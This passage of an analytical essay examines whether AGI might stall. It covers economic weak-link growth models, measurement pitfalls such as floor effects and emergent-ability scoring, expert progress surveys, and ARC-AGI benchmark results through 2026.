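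They first work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third, and unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP by nearly a fifth. But these results are very sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.5, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP by half, and if it were 0.75, GDP would more than triple. Jones seems to have since adopted a lower elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent, which is what the formula gives at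 an elasticity of 0.2.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model such estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Computers have also become much more powerful since the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for them fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. But these computers could do only certain tasks, so the evidence is weaker for machines that might do the remaining ones.

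The formula also leaves everyone in their present job. In an economy where people do every task equally well, suppose unlimited machines take over 95 per cent of the tasks. If the remaining workers stay where they are, output rises to 3.6 times its original level. If everyone moves to the last 5 per cent, each of those tasks has 20 times as many people, and output rises to about 72 times its original level. Real workers could not all retrain as electricians or nurses, so the gain would be smaller, but the one-off estimates are clearly on the low side.

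To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, with machines taking over about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

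Their key assumption is that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those where human labour is especially expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while things people do without thinking, such as walking, tend to be hard for them. On this assumption, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The estimate was 5 points in the February version, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

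The model's projections for the future add research. New ideas make machines more productive, which leads to more automation, more output and more spending on research. The simulations run this process at two speeds, one typical of American business since 1950 and one typical of the computer industry.

| | AI continues past automation | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
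| Economic growth at the start | 2.0 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Growth later | 2.5 per cent by 2075 | Over 6 per cent by 2030, nearly 10 by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks | Growth eventually falls back to a low rate | Growth eventually falls back to a low rate |

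Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and by May 2026 the growth figure in Jones's slides was 13 per cent, up from nearly 10 in the March version. The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Growth speeds up in every case, but slowly, because people improve slowly at the tasks left to them.

The model comes closest to a stall when people must always do 3 per cent of tasks. At the slower speed, the growth path in this case is indistinguishable from the others for about 75 years. If the model is right, forecasters could not tell from economic statistics for decades whether some human work was permanently out of AI's reach.

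### Coey and Bayesian Investor on weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is a reasonable account of past automation but unlikely to change an AI optimist's mind. One of Coey's objections is that research in the model is undirected. A single stock of ideas raises machine productivity in every task. Each task's productivity equals that stock raised to some power, times a factor f(i) that is fixed for that task. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would earn the most.

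That is a good reason to expect faster growth than the model predicts, provided that research can ease the bottlenecks. If f(i) is zero for some task, more ideas leave it at zero. Aiming research at the task helps only if it can change f(i), so the dispute is over the fourth premise, that the component stays stuck even under focused effort.

Coey would also add a stock of digital workers, which investment could expand much faster than the human population grows. This would relieve any shortage of people for tasks that AI can do. But on a task that requires a stuck component, a million digital workers would produce no more than one would, though they would free people to do that task.

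The model's parameters come from decades in which AI hardly mattered, and AI might change them by making it easier for scientists to combine earlier work or choose promising experiments. The model also assigns each task entirely to people or entirely to machines, but in practice AI often helps a person do a task better. If it helps with bottleneck tasks, the economy can speed up even if those tasks aren't automated. Coey suggests extending the model to cover both points but admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds itself up.

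The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation. The blogger thinks the long tail of hard-to-automate tasks existed because machines were single-purpose, and that the data, some of which end in 2017, are too old to show the effect of AI that can learn many tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on, reasoning that robots now mainly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering.

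The blogger overstates the case in claiming that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If machines did all the work and the elasticity was low, a shortage of electricity would hold back output just as a shortage of labour does. The difference is that machines can build power stations faster than people can raise and train new workers. The blogger expects energy to be among the next limits, and thinks Jones's model would produce forecasts similar to the blog's given the same assumptions about automation. So the two sides mostly agree on the mathematics of weak links, but disagree about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks.

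### Getting by without the missing ability

A more direct objection to the second premise is that abilities differ from tasks. Jones and Tonetti separate tasks from the procedures for doing them. Farming has always required tilling the soil, but no single procedure for tilling was essential, since people have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor.

Human abilities look more like procedures for doing tasks than like tasks themselves. An accountant has to know on Tuesday what the client said on Monday, but can either remember it or look it up. So even if tasks are strong complements, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the abilities used to do them could be good substitutes for one another.

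Even a weak workaround can make a big difference. For the AI with nine perfect scores and a zero, a workaround equivalent to a score of 50 on the missing ability would raise the harmonic mean from 0 to 91. One equivalent to a score of 10 would raise it to 53.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. One example is a model that recalls facts unreliably and compensates by searching the web or a database. They object that search hides the weakness and doesn't replace a memory that grows with experience. This is a fair point about what the model can do unaided, but if search reliably gives the right answer, the poor recall no longer matters for that task.

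Cost is a more serious problem. They argue that long contexts, the usual substitute for lasting memory, are expensive and fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If a workaround's cost grows in proportion to the length of the job, cheaper computing can eventually make it affordable. If its cost grows much faster than that, or its quality collapses beyond a certain length, the missing ability is still necessary for long jobs, though not for short ones.

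Success with easy tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the hard ones. *AI and Scale* (2026) finds something similar in a model of how firms adopt computer vision. Training a vision system has a large fixed cost, so AI's advantage over workers depends on the scale of the task. As automation spreads, labour and AI shift from substitutes to complements, with the elasticity of substitution between them falling from above one to below one. The paper studies firms rather than abilities, but workarounds could follow the same pattern if developers use them first where they work best.

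The last missing ability might also be worth more than the ones before it. According to *Workflows and Automation*, people often get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group may hardly raise output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because the firm can then hand the whole group over to machines. If AI systems without lasting memory can do many parts of a job but not the whole job, their modest economic effect so far could understate what lasting memory would add.

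The second premise must be defended separately for each component. Defending it for lasting memory is much harder than pointing to a zero on a test. It requires naming work that AGI must do, showing that the work depends on lasting memory, and showing that notes, search and other tools cannot practically replace that memory.

### What can happen without AGI

How much the second premise matters depends on what one wants to forecast. The ten-ability definition treats abilities as the strictest kind of complements, since failing at one is enough to rule out AGI. OpenAI's definition requires only most economically valuable work, so success in some jobs can make up for failure in others, as in a sum. The same AI could meet one definition and fail the other. A stricter definition makes the premise easier to defend, but we could then infer less about AI's effects on the world from a stall before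 AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can design and produce a pandemic pathogen, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and AI that can do all of AI research without people. Even if memory holds up AGI for decades, developments as important as these could happen in the meantime.

A missing ability holds back the economy less when people can supply it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than people could. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the other tasks in a radiologist's job. Automating three quarters of a job can raise the pay of those who do the rest, if the rest still requires a person.

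Economists disagree about how large AI's total effect could be while people still do some tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, Epoch's own growth model, growth can increase enormously without AI automating a very high fraction of tasks, mainly because companies can add AI workers much faster than a population can grow. Jones and Tonetti find that the last few tasks hold growth back for decades. Both results are mathematically possible, and they differ largely because the models make different assumptions about the remaining tasks. In both models, AI can have a large effect before it has every human ability.

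Science has the same mixture of tasks. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If that continued, the human steps would limit how much AI could speed up a research project, as Amdahl's law describes, but projects would still finish, some of them many times sooner.

An AI may need even fewer abilities to cause harm. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because breaking a single link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attack is also a chain of tasks and could fail at its weakest link, but a human attacker can do the steps that the AI cannot.

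## What counts as negligible progress

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the third premise, that progress on at least one substantial missing component is negligible, because a score can stay at zero for years while the ability behind it improves. Many tests register nothing until the ability is fairly good, which psychologists call a floor effect.

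### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success on each step (per cent) | Chance of completing all 20 | Likely score out of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| 60 | 1 in 27,000 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 in 1,250 | 0 |
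| 80 | 1.2 per cent | About 1 |
| 90 | 12 per cent | About 12 |
| 99 | 82 per cent | About 82 |

A developer who raised a model's success rate on each step from 50 to 70 per cent would eliminate two fifths of its errors, but the model would still most likely score zero. A later rise from 80 to 99 per cent would increase the score from about 1 to about 82. Anyone who followed only the scores would see no progress for years and then what looked like a breakthrough.

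A score of zero is also compatible with substantial ability. If a model fails every one of n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For 100 attempts at 20-step tasks, that is a 3 per cent success rate, which corresponds to getting about 84 per cent of the steps right. Even 100,000 failures in a row would be consistent with getting 59 per cent of the steps right.

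Once a model is good, the same arithmetic misleads in the other direction, by making a large gain look small. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the model's chance of finishing it drops to one half. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy on each step. It is about 7 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 138 at 99.5 per cent. A test of single steps would show a gain of half a percentage point between the last two, although the model can handle tasks twice as long.

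Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as more words came in. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group tested fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. One reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record, the lower the accuracy at turn 100.

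Larger models were no less prone to this weakness, so someone who tracked it only by model size would have recorded no progress. Models that reason in writing before they answer hardly suffered from it. Without written reasoning, the model DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn, whereas its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend to either go well or fail badly. If errors cluster in the bad runs, more of the other runs are error-free, so the chance of finishing is higher than the table shows for the same average success rate. A score of zero on the whole task would then rule out a somewhat wider range of average success rates.

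### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about this problem for several years. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, and scores jumped at that size. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

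One of their cases should make anyone who defends the third premise cautious. Word in Context tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and recommended trying a different kind of model. Google then built PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. Scaling up the same method was enough, even though scores had been flat and experts had a plausible theory of what was wrong with the method.

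Wei and colleagues acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains. On six of the tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answers rose even while their scores stayed flat.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this could explain most of the reported jumps. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. When they rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many symbols would have to change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the smallest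 models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by setting a strict enough pass mark. However, they did not claim that real jumps never happen.

Later work has partly supported both sides. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer the same question repeatedly, up to about 100,000 times, until one or two answers were right, and scored them by the share of attempts that were right. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size. The researchers could use the smaller models' results to predict a larger model's score on a programming test to within 0.05 per cent. The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the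 time.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found flat stretches in performance that better scoring did not remove. The researchers trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 tests with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until about that point.

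Multiple-choice exam scores can miss progress, though. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed that these scores depend on the probability a model gives to the listed wrong options as well as to the right one. A model can therefore give the right answer more probability without choosing it more often.

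Other reviews also found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives modular arithmetic, chemical elements and some translation tasks as examples. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier data and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. By August 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) had summarised the literature as showing that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

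Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a good explanation for some of the jumps that remain. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting state and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error. But the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A company that trains one model of each size would therefore see repeated failures and then a sudden success, even though the chance of success had been rising throughout.

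One ability in the same experiments really was stuck. Models with only one layer added numbers of the lengths they had practised perfectly, but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the researchers made that layer. Some models of a fixed width succeeded once they had three layers. This is a toy example, but it shows that one kind of effort can yield nothing when another kind would work.

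*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a way to detect early signs of an ability during training, which could help distinguish an ability that is stuck from one that is about to appear. The method gave no false alarms in 18 training runs where the researchers had prevented the ability from appearing by removing the necessary data or changing the model's design. With so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. Outsiders cannot use it on a company's models without access to the training process. It also applies only to a single training run, whereas the third premise is about years of research.

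### Hanson's survey of experts

Many abilities have no test that goes back far enough, so a forecaster may have to ask the people who work on them. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, began asking experienced researchers in *AI Progress Estimate* how far their subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived of it 20 years earlier, because with hindsight one can always define a subfield in which progress was great.

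AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). Most were between 5 and 10 per cent. The last column below shows how long the whole distance would take at the same pace, including the 20 years already spent.

| Subfield | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years (per cent) | Time for the whole distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | None left |
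| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20 | 100 years |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10 | 200 years |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5 | 400 years |
| Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1 | Over 2,000 years |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1 | Over 2,000 years |
| Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5 | Over 4,000 years |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used these answers to estimate a date for human-level AI. An answer in 2012 of 5 per cent progress over the previous 20 years implies 400 years in all. Subtracting those 20 years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372 years. That was also the median for the whole survey, and it puts human-level AI in 2392.

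The calculation assumes that progress continues at its past average rate, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts presents both as simplifications. The second contradicts the argument for a stall. If AGI requires every missing component, it arrives with the slowest of them, and the same survey then implies more than 2,000 years, or more than 4,000 if AGI has to explain itself in terms people understand. (Robotic grasping would not count if AGI means cognitive work only.)

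These larger figures are much less reliable than the 372 years. The slowest subfield is the most extreme of about 15 informal answers, so its figure is the most likely to be badly wrong. Dividing by a very small number also magnifies any error in it. If an expert answers 0.5 per cent when the truth is 0.1 per cent, the estimate falls from 20,000 years to 4,000, and nobody can judge progress in a research field that precisely. Even on natural language processing, a second expert gave 10 per cent in 2016, which doubles the total time to 200 years. The third premise depends on distinguishing very slow progress from none, and guesses like these cannot do that. Several of these subfields have also moved much faster since.

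A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 asked nearly the same question, and AI Impacts extrapolated its 107 usable answers in the same way. The median was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Experience explains part of the difference:

- researchers with under 10 years in their subfield implied 24 years
- those with at least 10 years implied 86
- those with at least 20 years, of whom there were only eight, implied 142

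If most of the progress was recent, newcomers would have seen a high rate, while veterans would have averaged that rate with the slow years before it. 67 per cent of respondents did think progress in their subfield was speeding up.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson prefers the judgment of people who have worked on hard problems for 20 years. He argues that they know all the obstacles that remain, whereas people who answer a general question about AI rely on simple theories and neglect the details. But he grants that past experience is only relevant if the problems, tools and incentives stay similar.

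### A thousandfold every twenty years

In 2021 the researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman objected that the 372-year figure has an absurd implication. Their argument runs as follows.

1. During the 20 years before the survey, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. The reported 5 to 10 per cent was the result of that growth.
2. Extrapolating the same rate of progress means assuming that computing power keeps growing in the same way. A tenfold fall in its price every 7.7 years comes to a factor of about 10^48 over 372 years. Economic growth of 3.5 per cent a year would multiply spending by another 10^5.
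3. Human-level AI would therefore take about 10^53 times more computing power. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so the total would be about 10^76.
4. That is far more than evolution used to produce human beings. It is even more than anyone could have performed with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, given the physical minimum of energy that ordinary computing requires.
5. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, the real requirement must be much lower, and the extrapolation is wrong.

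Xu and Shulman think that most perceived progress comes late, in the last few multiplications of computing power, so they do not conclude that the experts misjudged their fields. For comparison, a dollar that grows by 10 per cent a year takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, but only 24 more to reach $10 billion. Someone who assumed that every billion would take as long as the first would expect to wait about 2,170 years in total. Evolution may have been similar. Few people would rate a chimpanzee as 90 per cent of the way to human ability, but chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 per cent of the time that evolution took to produce humans.

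This objection is strong against the 372-year estimate and even stronger against the 2,000-year estimate for the slowest subfields, which would imply about 10^260 times more computing power from falling prices alone. It is weaker against the shorter estimates. For the 142 years that the veterans of 2016 implied, Xu and Shulman get about 10^43 operations, which they regard as extremely high but more arguable. They object to the 36-year estimate mainly because spending on the largest models cannot keep growing as fast as it has.

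However, researchers might not know how to build AGI even with unlimited computing power. If so, the thousandfold growth in computing happened while a subfield lacked a necessary idea, and extrapolating that growth over 372 years does not show how long finding the idea will take. A lack of computing power was not what held back the one-layer models, which could not add longer numbers even when they were made wider.

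Hanson cannot easily use this counter-reply, because he has suggested that algorithms improve mostly because better hardware lets researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing power. The counter-reply also does not support the 372-year extrapolation as it stands, because with 10^53 times more computing power, people could repeat something like evolution's search without understanding intelligence. It does support a different forecast, in which computing power stops growing long before that point and the date depends on when someone has the necessary idea, which nobody can schedule.

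An expert would report the same tiny fraction of progress whether the ability was going to arrive late and fast, as Xu and Shulman expect, or was stuck. Experts' impressions of how far there is left to go therefore cannot establish the third premise.

### A test for negligible progress

A direct measurement can do better, but only if the results being compared are comparable. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems and found that the tests kept changing. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, revised its set of tasks. Among seven models it had measured with both sets, a doubling of task length on the old set corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Such a revision could account for part of any apparent change in the speed of progress. METR's programme also produced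 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the record, so those 52 are not independent confirmations of a trend.

Scores can also rise without any improvement in the ability they measure. Costa notes that a larger computing budget or better supporting software can raise an unchanged model's score. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with and without its earlier reasoning are an example.

A claim of negligible progress on a component is credible if it passes the following test.

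1. Give the old and new systems the same tasks, tools and computing budget.
2. Score individual steps and shorter versions as well as the whole task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to put easy and hard tests on one scale, but this helps only if the easy ones measure the same ability.
3. Check that the result does not depend on one way of scoring, one set of questions or one way of phrasing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such checks for claims that an ability has suddenly appeared, and they are just as useful for claims that it has not.
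4. Include experimental systems that researchers built for this ability, and several training runs of each if possible. A commercial product may score zero because its developers left the ability out.
5. Find the fastest improvement that the results allow, and work out when it would reach the required level if it continued. If that is after the end of the forecast period, progress so far is negligible for that forecast.

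Percentages are a poor scale for the last step, because going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the errors, while going from 50 to 51 hardly changes them. One alternative is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent, 2.2 at 90 and 4.6 at 99. No scale is right for every case. Costa compared six models' scores on an exam and on a harder successor. On the log-odds scale, the scores were about equally spread out on both exams, but on a logarithmic scale they were twice as spread out on the harder one.

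Passing the test would support the third premise but not the fourth, that progress will stay negligible. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, the probability of a correct exam answer was flat shortly before the ability appeared, so the ability might well have passed the test at that point.

Suppose an ability requires 99 per cent success on each of 20 steps, and the best system two years ago managed 50 per cent. If today's best manages 60 per cent, reaching 99 would take about 21 more years at the same pace in log-odds. That is slow progress, even though both systems would score zero on the whole task. If today's best manages only 51 per cent, it would take nearly 230 years. But if each system was measured on 1,000 attempts at a step, today's true success rate could be as high as 55 per cent, which would cut the wait to about 40 years. At that pace, progress would be negligible for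 a forecast that ends in 2040 but not for one that ends in 2080.

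## How long problems resist focused effort

The fourth premise is that the missing component would remain unsolved even under focused effort. Nobody can observe future failures, so the best evidence is how long earlier problems stayed unsolved after people began seriously working on them.

### Three versions of a puzzle test

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Version 2, from March 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle, and people need about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds. Version 3, from March 2026, is the set of games without instructions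 that GPT-6 Astra played so well.

The scores below are percentages, and those for version 3 come from the organisers' standard software.

| Date | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7 | | |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6 | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
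| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 |

Language models hardly improved on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, while developers made them enormously larger. Scores then jumped with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 reached 87.5 per cent when OpenAI gave it 172 times as much computing power as in its lower-compute setting. Two weeks earlier, ARC Prize (2024) had written that the test remained unsolved after five months with a $1 million prize, and called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". That was true of the contest, which required a cheap, open-source solution. But OpenAI had almost certainly built o3 by then, which shows that outsiders can believe a problem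 is stuck when a company has already solved it.

Version 1 of the ARC-AGI test went unsolved for five years, but for most of that time few people were working on it. The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000, and two more in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The prize money reached $1 million only in 2024, the year the test was beaten.

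Version 2 attracted far more work from the start. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered the contest and the best scored 24 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, at 89.2 per cent by June 2026. No team in the contest passed its 85 per cent threshold until the 2026 edition, when four did so with open-source software that runs offline. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

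AI systems solved version 3, ARC-AGI-3, faster than the earlier versions. The best systems scored under 1 per cent when it came out on 25 March 2026, and still did in May. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that by 2 September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own. The organisers had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could win, but with OpenAI's software Astra needed about half as many as people did.

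This rise was fast partly because of the scoring. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the marks for a level, and one that takes more than five times as many is cut off and gets nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first two levels, taking twice as many moves as the human baseline, would score 5 per cent. The March 2026 scores therefore somewhat understated the models' ability, as scores on all-or-nothing tests often do.

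The standard software also understated what the models could do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model, once it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories instead of losing the oldest part. But the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September happened under the standard software, so most of it came from better models.

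### What solved the puzzles

Developers spent billions of dollars on language models between 2020 and 2024, and gained five percentage points on version 1. This slow progress doesn't show that the ability resists focused effort in the sense used here, because almost all the money paid for larger models and more text, not for work on unfamiliar problems. It does show that scaling up failed, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on version 1 if they could not reason before answering.

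The solution was a new general method. In ARC Prize's analysis of o3, Chollet argues that adapting to something new takes both knowledge and a way to recombine it, and that the GPT models had plenty of knowledge but no way to recombine it. The o-series models search through possible chains of reasoning while they work on a task, and Chollet concluded that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same results from GPT-4. OpenAI did not develop this method for grid puzzles, although it did train the tested version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

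People who worked directly on the puzzles also succeeded, using tiny systems that can only solve grid puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters that solved 45 per cent of version 1 and 8 per cent of version 2. A year later, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) described a 75-million-parameter model that needed about four hours on a single chip, including training. It scored about 76 per cent on the public puzzles of version 1, roughly the same as o3, but only 17 per cent on version 2.

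"Focused effort" can therefore mean work aimed at a test, which can raise the score without producing the ability, or work aimed at the ability itself, which may not involve the test at all. The fourth premise is about the second kind. The premise also has to cover untried methods, since an observer in early 2024 who knew only about scaling would have had four years of evidence for it and still been wrong by the end of the year.

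### Whether the ability came with the score

Models can do well on a benchmark without improving at the ability it is meant to measure, and ARC Prize suspects that this partly happened with the first two versions of its benchmark. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither the puzzles nor the colours. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few of the test's puzzles are unfamiliar to the model.

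Smaller models' scores are better evidence that the first two versions were too narrow. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on version 1 and 81.7 per cent on version 2, but 2.6 per cent on version 3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89, 61 and 3 per cent. If success on the grids in versions 1 and 2 had shown a general ability to adapt, these models should have scored higher on the unfamiliar games in version 3, even with its severe scoring.

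Version 3 is harder to train for. Its public set has only 25 games, and the designers deliberately made the private ones different. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that researchers wrote software around three public games and then tried it on others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. OpenAI's set-up for Astra instead relies on general features that any customer can use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings as fair if testers report them along with the cost.

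Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* also quotes Chollet as saying, when the best models scored under 1 per cent, that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. A sceptic's prediction made before the result is stronger evidence than an explanation afterwards, so it is reasonable to conclude that the best models have gained the ability to work out the rules and aims of small, closed worlds, though not necessarily anything broader. Astra, which mastered the games, scored less than half marks on multi-step office workflows.

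"Humans score 100 per cent" means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics had resisted far more effort than any puzzle contest. The cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns covering a network with loops so that each link lies on exactly two of them, dates from the 1970s. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved it by July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, by September Astra had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

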